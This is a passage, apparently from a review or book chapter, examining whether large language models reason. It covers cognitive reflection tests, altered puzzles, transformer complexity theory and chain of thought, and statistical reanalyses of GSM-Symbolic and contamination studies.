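*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) applied this research to AI. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Saying "the dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is a formal error, while saying that Janet has 12 eggs left when she has nine is a functional error, even if the English is perfect. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other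 people, none of which is specific to language.

By this standard, the language models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word is enough to master the form of a language but not necessarily its use. They also warned against the opposite mistake of inferring from a model's poor reasoning that it is a poor model of language.

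On the System 1 and System 2 account, models lack deliberation, so giving them more steps might be enough. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models may instead need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, which engineers could build in or might emerge during training. Their proposal resembles Bengio and Hu's separation of the world model from the inference machine, but it starts from the brain rather than from statistics.

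Hanna and colleagues looked for such a separation in five language models. They searched for a circuit for each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional. A circuit is a small part of the network that can do the task even when the rest receives misleading input. One formal task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. If the models were organised like the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped a lot with one another and very little with those for functional tasks.

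The circuits for formal and functional tasks overlapped very little, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks. The models therefore had nothing that clearly corresponded to a single language network. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests that the formal tasks may share some mechanisms. The experiment partly supports the idea that separation can emerge without anyone designing it, but it does not show that more separation would make a model better at mathematics.

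The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the success of language models. In *Language and Thought*, he argues that only AI systems with extensive training on language can reason across many subjects, and that this shows how useful language is for thinking. His explanation is that text is compressed. It leaves out most of the detail of a situation and keeps what people care about, so predicting what comes next is much easier in text than in video. The whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, the size of little more than 30 seconds of very low-quality video. In a note added in 2026, he says the arrival of reasoning models supports his view.

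The brain evidence does not refute him, because a machine could use text for work that people do in another way. Kean and colleagues also accept that people use words, digits and diagrams to offload intermediate results, and a chain of thought does much the same for a model. The evidence from scans and patients is therefore a good reason not to infer mathematical ability from fluent prose, but a much weaker reason to think that a system trained on prose could never acquire it.

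### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. It consists of short problems with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind, and the bat-and-ball problem is the best known. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and together they cost 1.10:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer of 10 cents comes from subtracting $1 from $1.10, but a quick check rules it out, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

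The other two problems have different traps. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, 100 machines also take five minutes to make 100, but many people follow the pattern of the numbers and answer 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake after 47 days, though the intuitive answer is 24.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 new versions of each problem and gave them to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. They also tested people, keeping 455 after excluding 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. They counted the wrong answer that each problem was designed to provoke separately from other wrong answers.

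| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest and smallest models made the intuitive error less than 5% of the time, because they did not understand the problems well enough to be misled by them. For example, GPT-1 answered one question about doubling with "a lot". Larger models made the error more often, and the largest GPT-3 models made it 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-3-curie was right more often than the much more capable davinci-003, but only because it tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question, which happens to be the right answer to the widget problems.

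The intuitive errors then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. This change cannot be attributed to model size alone, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained the models. ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its responses, whereas davinci-003 had simply given an answer.

To test whether the written steps mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for davinci-003. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often set up or carried out the algebra badly. The result therefore supports the weak reading, that models only need more steps, less strongly than the drop in intuitive errors alone would suggest.

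Hagendorff and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, telling the ChatGPT models to answer as briefly as possible. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right and made intuitive errors on 10%. Most of the improvement since GPT-3 therefore did not depend on writing out steps for each question. They compare this to the way people develop good intuitions through practice.

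Another of their experiments suggests what such an intuition might consist of. They gave davinci-003 some solved examples before each question and let it answer without writing out any steps. On the doubling problems, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples. On the widget problems, it rose from 2% to 92% after two. On the bat-and-ball problems, it rose more slowly, reaching about 78% after 30.

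The same formula solves every problem of a given type. For the doubling problems, the answer is the total time minus one day. For the bat-and-ball problems, it is the total minus the price difference, divided by two. The examples may have taught the model to recognise the type and apply its formula without understanding why it works.

This makes the high scores of the ChatGPT models hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had used the three original problems word for word, and these were probably in the training data along with their answers. New versions prevent a model from recalling an answer such as "5 cents", but not from recalling how to solve similar problems. Mahowald and colleagues warn that questions merely similar to the training data can greatly inflate a score, and that researchers often cannot check for this because companies keep the data secret. Practice can also affect people's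 scores on the test, although psychologists dispute how much.

### Altered problems

A model that has learned to recognise a type of problem should fail when a problem looks familiar but needs a different solution. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* on GPT-4 and four other models, which they told to think step by step. They first changed the numbers in the doubling problems. In one version, a virus triples every day and infects a whole city in 6 days, and the question is when it had infected 1/27 of the population. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the answer is three days before the end, or day 3.

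The models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% on the original problems to 68.5% when two numbers changed, 53.1% when all three did, and 20.9% when letters replaced two of the numbers. Ma and colleagues argue that the mathematical principle stays the same, so anyone who understands it should do equally well on every version. But the new versions are also harder. A doubling population always reaches half its final size one step before the end, while finding when a population was 1/27 of its final size requires counting several steps and, in some versions, multiplying by the length of each step. So some decline would be unsurprising even in a model that understood the principle.

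Their second experiment is more telling because some of the altered problems were easier than the originals. The wording stayed much the same, but the virus now spread by a constant amount each day. Infecting half the population therefore took about half the time, which is the tempting wrong answer to the original problem. The models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, and about half of their wrong answers used the whole original method. People did better than before. The models had apparently learned the correct answer to a famous trick question and gave it even when there was no trick. Their errors may have been automatic, as System 1 errors are, but they were not the ones human intuition produces.

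Ma and colleagues report that average accuracy fell by up to 50%, but some drops were much larger. Altered versions of the bat-and-ball problem replaced the prices with walking distances that shared a stretch of path, so adding the distances counted that stretch twice. On these versions, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%. The human comparison is weak because it relied on five researchers from the same laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the questions.

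They also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Changing the numbers had no significant effect on its accuracy, which suggests that its longer chain of thought handled the extra steps. But when the principle changed, it got only 10.0% right, and 82.5% of its wrong answers were the answers to the original problems. Evidently, a model that misidentifies a problem at the start can reason at length about the wrong one.

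Ma and colleagues concluded that neither written steps nor training of this kind could fundamentally improve a language model's understanding of mathematics. That was too strong a conclusion from one early reasoning model and a set of puzzles that closely imitate well-known ones. Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, makes the conclusion very hard to defend as a general claim. Still, a model that can help prove a deep theorem might misread a disguised puzzle.

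### Errors that people's tests would miss

A model and a person may make similar errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test for different reasons. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the models' intuitive errors to a process like System 1 because the models had no means of deliberating before they wrote. They infer this from how the models are built, and the test scores do not establish it. Testing a model with and without written steps provides better evidence, because it changes the process and not just the question.

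Michal Kosinski, one of the three researchers, asked in an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) why the same behaviour should imply understanding in a person but not in a model. One answer is that a person who solves the bat-and-ball problem can usually solve an altered version too, so the score is a reasonable guide to a wider ability. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this was not true of the models they tested.

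McCoy and colleagues make the related objection that psychologists designed their tests around human weaknesses, so the tests are likely to miss weaknesses that only language models have. They propose starting from what the models were trained to do, which is to predict text from the internet, and working out which tasks this should make difficult. For example, researchers studying people would not think to compare counting to 29 with counting to 30, but 29 appears in text less often than 30, and GPT-4 failed at a counting task when the correct answer was 29.

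GPT-4 was about four times as accurate at decoding a shift cipher when the message was a probable sentence as when it was an improbable one. In this cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who knows the shift can decode each letter without considering the meaning of the message. GPT-4 also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

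For example, suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a rival by ten to one, but the rival is 50 times as common in ordinary text. A system that multiplied the two ratios would favour the wrong sentence by five to one. This would be a sensible way to read bad handwriting, where the letters are uncertain, but it is a mistake when a rule determines every letter. The probability of the input mattered less than that of the output. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into code, it correctly encoded 21% of the probable ones and 11% of the improbable ones.

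The pattern resembles the way people accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. In both cases, the plausibility of an answer affects a judgement that should depend only on a rule. Yet people who know a letter cipher can usually work through it one letter at a time, whatever the message is. The errors are similar, but the processes behind them may be quite different.

McCoy and colleagues found effects of probability in all five models they tested, including Claude 3 and Llama 3. They claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any task is impossible. In most experiments they asked only for an answer, and they acknowledge that a chain of thought can raise accuracy substantially.

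## What theory says a transformer can compute with and without written steps

A test score measures one trained model, and a better-trained model of the same design might score higher. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, addresses whether any setting of the parameters would let a model of that design solve the problem. For transformers, the answer depends heavily on whether the model can write intermediate steps.

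### Fixed depth and parallel work

Within a forward pass, each layer of a transformer works on all positions in the text at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer problem gives the network more positions to work on, and so more parallel computation, but no extra layers. The phrase "1-step parallel" on Bengio's slides is a less exact description of this limit.

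Theorists make the idea precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which pass zeros and ones through a series of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If each gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures how long the circuit takes.

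TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits made of these four gates can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that leaving out the majority gates gives a strictly smaller class, AC⁰.

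Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers directly. The usual proof of such a bound replaces each layer with a small circuit that computes the same function. The hardest part to replace is attention, which averages numbers from many positions, but majority gates allow a circuit to do this at a fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits produces another circuit of fixed depth.

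The proof assumes that the network stores each value using a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. For 2,048 tokens, the most that GPT-3 could take in, log₂ n is 11, just enough bits to give every position its own number. Some earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which no real computer has. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that if the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows, transformers face an even tighter limit. They fall within AC⁰ and eventually cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The number format used by Meta's Llama 2, for instance, has no value between 256 and 258, so the model cannot average evenly over 257 tokens.

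All these limits apply to solving a problem exactly for inputs of every length. A particular network may still solve every case short enough to fit in its input.

Parallel design also makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that parallelises equally well will have similar limits. They add that these limits might even help learning by ruling out some functions a network could otherwise fit, although they have no evidence of this.

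### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, ABCDE, and the task is to give their final order after a thousand instructions for rearranging them. The first four instructions are to swap the first two objects, move the first object to the end, and then repeat those two steps. The row becomes BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB, then ADEBC.

If each instruction turned a dial a certain number of places, a network could add up all the turns at once, because their order would not matter. Order does matter for shuffles. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects and then moving the first to the end gives ACDEB, but doing the same things in the opposite order gives CBDEA. Order also matters for shuffles of three or four objects, but circuits of fixed depth can handle those because their algebraic structure lets a circuit break the problem into simpler counting problems. Shuffles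 of five objects lack that structure.

A natural parallel method combines neighbouring pairs of instructions into single shuffles. A list of 1,024 becomes 512, then 256, and after ten rounds one shuffle is left, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at such a depth using gates with at most two inputs. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would lead to one for every problem in the class.

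Most theorists believe that no such method exists and that TC⁰ is therefore smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described the question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem in P as still open. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. So the claim that a transformer cannot compose shuffles without written steps depends on a widely held conjecture.

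The required depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, which also limits what the claim can explain. A million shuffles need only 20 rounds of combining, so a network with many dozens of layers might be deep enough for any list it is likely to be given. Problems in GSM8K take at most eight steps, so the TC⁰ bound cannot be why large models got them wrong.

### What written steps add

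If the model can write out its steps, it can write the new row after each instruction. It then needs only that row and the next instruction to produce the following row, and each of the five tokens in a row takes a single lookup. A thousand shuffles require 5,000 tokens, but the last row is no harder to work out than the first.

Li and colleagues proved that this works for much more than shuffles. For any circuit with T gates, where T grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, there is a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision that computes the same result in about T written steps. In their proof, the model writes the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit that checks whether x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1 has a NOT gate on x₁ and an AND gate that combines the result with x₂. If both conditions hold, the model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate, and then 1 again,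 the output of the AND gate. In each pass, attention fetches the inputs to the next gate and the feed-forward network computes its output. The model writes that output as a token, so every layer of the next pass can use it.

This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that tell the network each token's position, so it needs a different network for every input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) avoids this by building a single network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. But it assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers.

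#### Experiments on serial tasks

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7 and is easy to do in parallel. The other three were composing shuffles of five objects, evaluating a circuit, and repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime. Theorists believe these three kinds of problem are inherently serial. Starting from 3 and repeatedly squaring modulo 101, for example, gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that, for certain large moduli, a hundred squarings can't be done much faster than one after another. The small primes in the experiment do not strictly meet the conditions for this assumption.

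Training on written steps gives a model more information as well as more computation. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained some models with hints, which meant that the models had to predict the intermediate results during training but never received them as input. Hints were enough for shallow models to add modulo 7 on lists of moderate length. On the three serial tasks, models that could read their own steps did much better than models with hints, especially when they had few layers. On shuffles, accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. With written steps, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. A chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it correctly.

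The written steps must also contain intermediate results. Wei and colleagues found that models gained nothing from writing a row of dots instead of their working. On Li and colleagues' account, dots don't help because they carry no result back to the bottom layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that dots leave a transformer within TC⁰ as long as their number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Dots may still allow more parallel work, which would fit the later finding that recent models can make some use of filler tokens.

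### How many steps a problem needs

Kolaitis and Sengupta survey what theorists know about the number of written steps. In the table, n is the input length and precision grows with log n. Some results also assume idealised attention.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything that takes time proportional to n, and nothing that takes more than about n² |
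| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. If n is 1,000 and each step is a single bit, log₂ n is about 10, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰, far too many to check in parallel.

Amiri and colleagues proved that for some problems, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, whatever the method. They proved this for parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), the median of a list and the middle digit of a product. For N-digit multiplication, they found a method that takes about N log N steps, compared with N² for the method taught in school. For 1,000 digits, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant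 factors. Their proofs concern worst cases and assume hard attention, in which each attention head takes information from only one position. It is not known whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could still learn.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, obtained similar lower bounds from a different simplification, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of the text. They then gave GPT-5.2 three tasks with inputs of increasing size, up to 101 items. The first was to decide whether a string contained more ones than zeros. The second was to decide whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, gave a multiple of a given number. The third was to decide whether a path of one-way links led from one point to another.

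With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. The researchers also tested the model with internal reasoning off but told it to write out its steps in a fixed number of words. On the second and third tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough even for the largest inputs.

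Steps of this kind take a lot of computation because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the attention computation.

Asking for written steps helped little on the task of comparing ones and zeros. GPT-5.2 often refused to count one by one, or gave a wrong total without counting, although its good results with internal reasoning suggest that it could count. A theorem that a suitable chain of steps exists does not guarantee that a model will write it. Stanovich's distinction between the ability to deliberate and the disposition to do so seems to apply here.

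### Failures inside the bound

A single majority gate can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros. This task is therefore well within TC⁰, and the limits of TC⁰ don't explain why GPT-5.2 fails at it without reasoning. They don't explain failures at multiplication either. Integer multiplication is also in TC⁰, because a circuit can multiply all pairs of digits at the same time and then use majority gates to add the products at a fixed depth. Yet transformers learn multiplication much less well than addition.

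Precision may be part of the reason. Amiri and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer with fixed precision can add numbers of any length but cannot multiply them. Their main explanation is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The string 1011 has an odd number of ones, and flipping any of its four bits makes the number even, so parity has a sensitivity of 4 on this string. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity but only about 8 for majority, because flipping one bit rarely changes which value is more common.

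Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that if a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can represent it only with parameters so finely balanced that slight changes cause large errors. Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not find such parameters in practice for long inputs.

The middle digits of a product are especially sensitive because each depends on many digits of both factors, while the last digit depends only on the factors' last digits. Small trained transformers make most of their multiplication mistakes in the middle digits. Written steps help because each step can have low sensitivity even if the whole problem does not. For the parity of 1011, a model can write the running results 1, 1, 0 and 1, each of which depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Amiri and colleagues trained models to do this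 on strings of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when they wrote only about every third running result, but longer gaps caused failures.

A chain of thought can therefore help even when a problem doesn't need more depth, because it replaces a function that is hard to learn with several that are easy. This explains the gains on school arithmetic more plausibly than the TC⁰ bound does, although the proofs about sensitivity deal with strings of bits, not word problems.

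*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including the TC⁰ bound, with the performance of trained models that answered directly. No theory accounted for all the results, and predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. A transformer may still be unable to do a task that an upper bound such as TC⁰ does not rule out. Even if a researcher can construct suitable parameters by hand, training may not find them.

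Parity belongs to TC⁰, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training examples, which suggests a problem with training rather than with what the network can represent. Small transformers did learn the majority task, and they still succeeded on strings longer than those in training. GPT-5.2's failure on majority without reasoning therefore probably comes from what it learned from its data, not from the transformer design.

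### Learning to write the steps

Proving that a transformer can represent a step-by-step method also doesn't show that it will learn the method. For a simplified case, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to follow an object through a series of shuffles by writing down each intermediate position. Huang and colleagues describe this as the first such proof for a problem outside TC⁰, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

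The layer's feed-forward network first learns to apply one action to one state, such as "swap the first two" to "the object is in position 2". The attention step then learns to find the next action and the current state in the text. Applying an action is no harder in a long problem than in a short one, but finding the right action becomes harder as the list grows because the other actions draw some of the attention away from it.

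When the actions were rotations of a dial with six positions, a model trained with the method on problems with five actions was almost perfect on problems with 160. When they were shuffles of five objects, the method extended only to a small multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute this to distractors. Many different shuffles move an object from position 2 to position 4, so a model that attends partly to the wrong shuffle may still give the right answer, in which case training does not correct its attention. But 24 of the 120 possible shuffles, or one in five, make that move, and one in six rotations takes the dial from one given position to another. The proportion of distractors in the experiment was therefore similar for both tasks and cannot be the only cause of such a large difference.

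Huang and colleagues extended the model's range on shuffles by training it on its own output. After training on problems with five actions, the model produced solutions to problems with ten, which they used to train it further. They repeated the process with 20 and 40 actions. The model was then almost perfect on problems with up to 160 actions, although nobody had given it correct solutions longer than five actions.

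The setting is far simpler than a language model. The proof fixes most of the attention parameters at zero, and the original training examples contain every intermediate state. The result is therefore about learning to carry out a given method. A model solving a new mathematics problem also has to choose the method.

### The weak reading and the strong reading

On serial computation, the theory favours the weak reading, that the network is adequate and only needs more steps. Without written tokens, the stack of layers is limited to problems in TC⁰, but with enough of them the same stack can solve every problem in P. The steps must build on one another, which is a reason to expect one long chain to solve some problems that many short ones cannot. Other architectures might do the same work with less computation, but serial computation does not require them.

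The strong reading's claim about training still holds. Parity and multiplication show that a network can fail at problems whose solutions it can represent, and GPT-5.2's refusals to count show that a model might not use a method even when it probably can. The theorems also assume every step is correct, whereas a real model's errors compound along the chain.

Serial computation is only one of the five abilities that Bengio and others thought were missing. The proofs assume a procedure given in advance, as a circuit or a Turing machine program, which the transformer only has to execute. They are not evidence that a model with unlimited room to write would detect its mistakes, abandon bad approaches or estimate its uncertainty accurately.

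## Controlled experiments with reworded school problems

A proof that a transformer could follow a procedure does not show that a trained model follows one when it solves a school problem. The model might instead remember the problem, or recognise its wording and imitate the solution to a similar one. Researchers test for this by changing details that do not affect the method. For example, the same steps lead to the answer whether Janet keeps ducks or Maria keeps geese, and whether the birds lay 16 eggs or 23. If a model reliably solves the original but fails on reworded versions, its success depended on something other than the method. The System 1 account predicts such failures in a system that lacks compact abstractions.

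### Newly written problems

The questions and answers of a public test such as GSM8K can end up in the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without using a language model, and the researchers kept the set private.

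The comparison between GSM8K and the new set, GSM1k, is fair only if they are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

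The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no decline. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, so memory of particular questions had raised its score but did not account for most of it.

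Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. The correlation between this measure and the drop on GSM1k was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Developers can also inflate a score without leaking any questions, for example by collecting training data that resembles the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

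Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a decline. The company is unlikely to have removed test questions from only its largest model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the test.

### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, took a more systematic approach in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one original question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and the rest bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14, and the template allows any numbers that give a sensible answer.

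They generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and divided them into 50 tests of 100 questions. They gave the tests to 25 models, from small open ones with two billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model first saw eight worked examples and then wrote a chain of thought, so a lack of written steps cannot explain the failures.

Average accuracy stayed close to that on the original questions when only the names changed, although scores varied from test to test. Accuracy fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both did. Gemma-2-9B's best and worst results on the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points, even though every test required the same reasoning.

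The researchers then made the problems harder by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = 31 dollars. An extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = 24 dollars. Another clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the answer to $18.

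The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last column is for problems with one irrelevant clause.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
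| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems had almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy, and adding two clauses had no effect on o1-preview's. The small models did much worse on longer problems. Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause slightly improved its accuracy on problems of that kind but lowered its accuracy on problems with two extra clauses.

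Arithmetic slips explain only part of this. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97.1% of the equations were correct in the solutions that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B wrote for the longest problems. At that rate, a model would get eight equations in a row right 79% of the time, but this one solved only 41.8% of those problems. Most of its failures must have come from choosing the wrong operations or leaving some out.

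They concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Part of their case was that scores on the 50 tests varied more as the problems got harder. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique in ICLR Blogposts by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, points out that scores vary more as accuracy falls towards 50%, whatever makes it fall. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of 10 × √(p(1 − p)) points, which is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy and 5 at 50%.

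### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

A small drop in accuracy across 5,000 questions is less certain than it might seem, because the amount of evidence depends mainly on the number of templates. A model that misunderstands how the bouncy balls relate to the other toys will probably get most of the 50 versions of that question wrong, so those 50 answers provide little more evidence than one or two would.

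Suppose a model always solves 90 of the templates and always fails on the other ten, so it gets 4,500 of the 5,000 variants right. Treating these answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points for its 90% accuracy. But for estimating how well the model does on school problems in general, the sample is really 100 problems, and the standard error is 3 points. The score on the originals is just as uncertain, because it also rests on 100 answers.

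Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's two scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. When they pooled results from seven models of different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a method that keeps track of which variants belong together. For each model, they fitted the equation

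log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a variant

The baseline can differ for each template, so a hard question and its 50 hard variants do not count as 51 separate failures. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with replacement and keeping all the variants of each template together.

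Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. At a 5% threshold, 20 tests produce one false alarm on average even if no model has really declined. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's decline remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and its odds of answering correctly were 0.23 times as high on a variant as on the original question. If Phi-2 would answer an original question correctly 80% of the time, its odds fall from 4 to 0.92 on the variant, which is a 48% chance of a correct answer.

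The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop from new names and numbers, but Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. The 25.6% matches the published result for the instruction-trained version of the same model, including the margin of error, so the original table probably repeats that figure by mistake. The base version of Llama-3-8B has the same problem. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found come from these models.

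#### Larger numbers and other prompts

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. In the toy template, the total can be anything from 100 to 500, which excludes the original 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that numbers closer to the originals would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 82.1% to 86.6%. They estimated a gain of less than one percentage point for Llama-3-8B-instruct.

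Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, which roughly counts the digits. When they included this measure in the equation, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models.

They then tested those eight models with four other prompt formats. Two showed worked solutions in plain English, one of them under headings for what is given and what to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these formats. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when it answered in English. When it wrote programs, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants with one format, and 66.0% and 63.8% with the other. This suggests that Phi-2 could usually set up the altered problems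 but had trouble calculating with the larger numbers.

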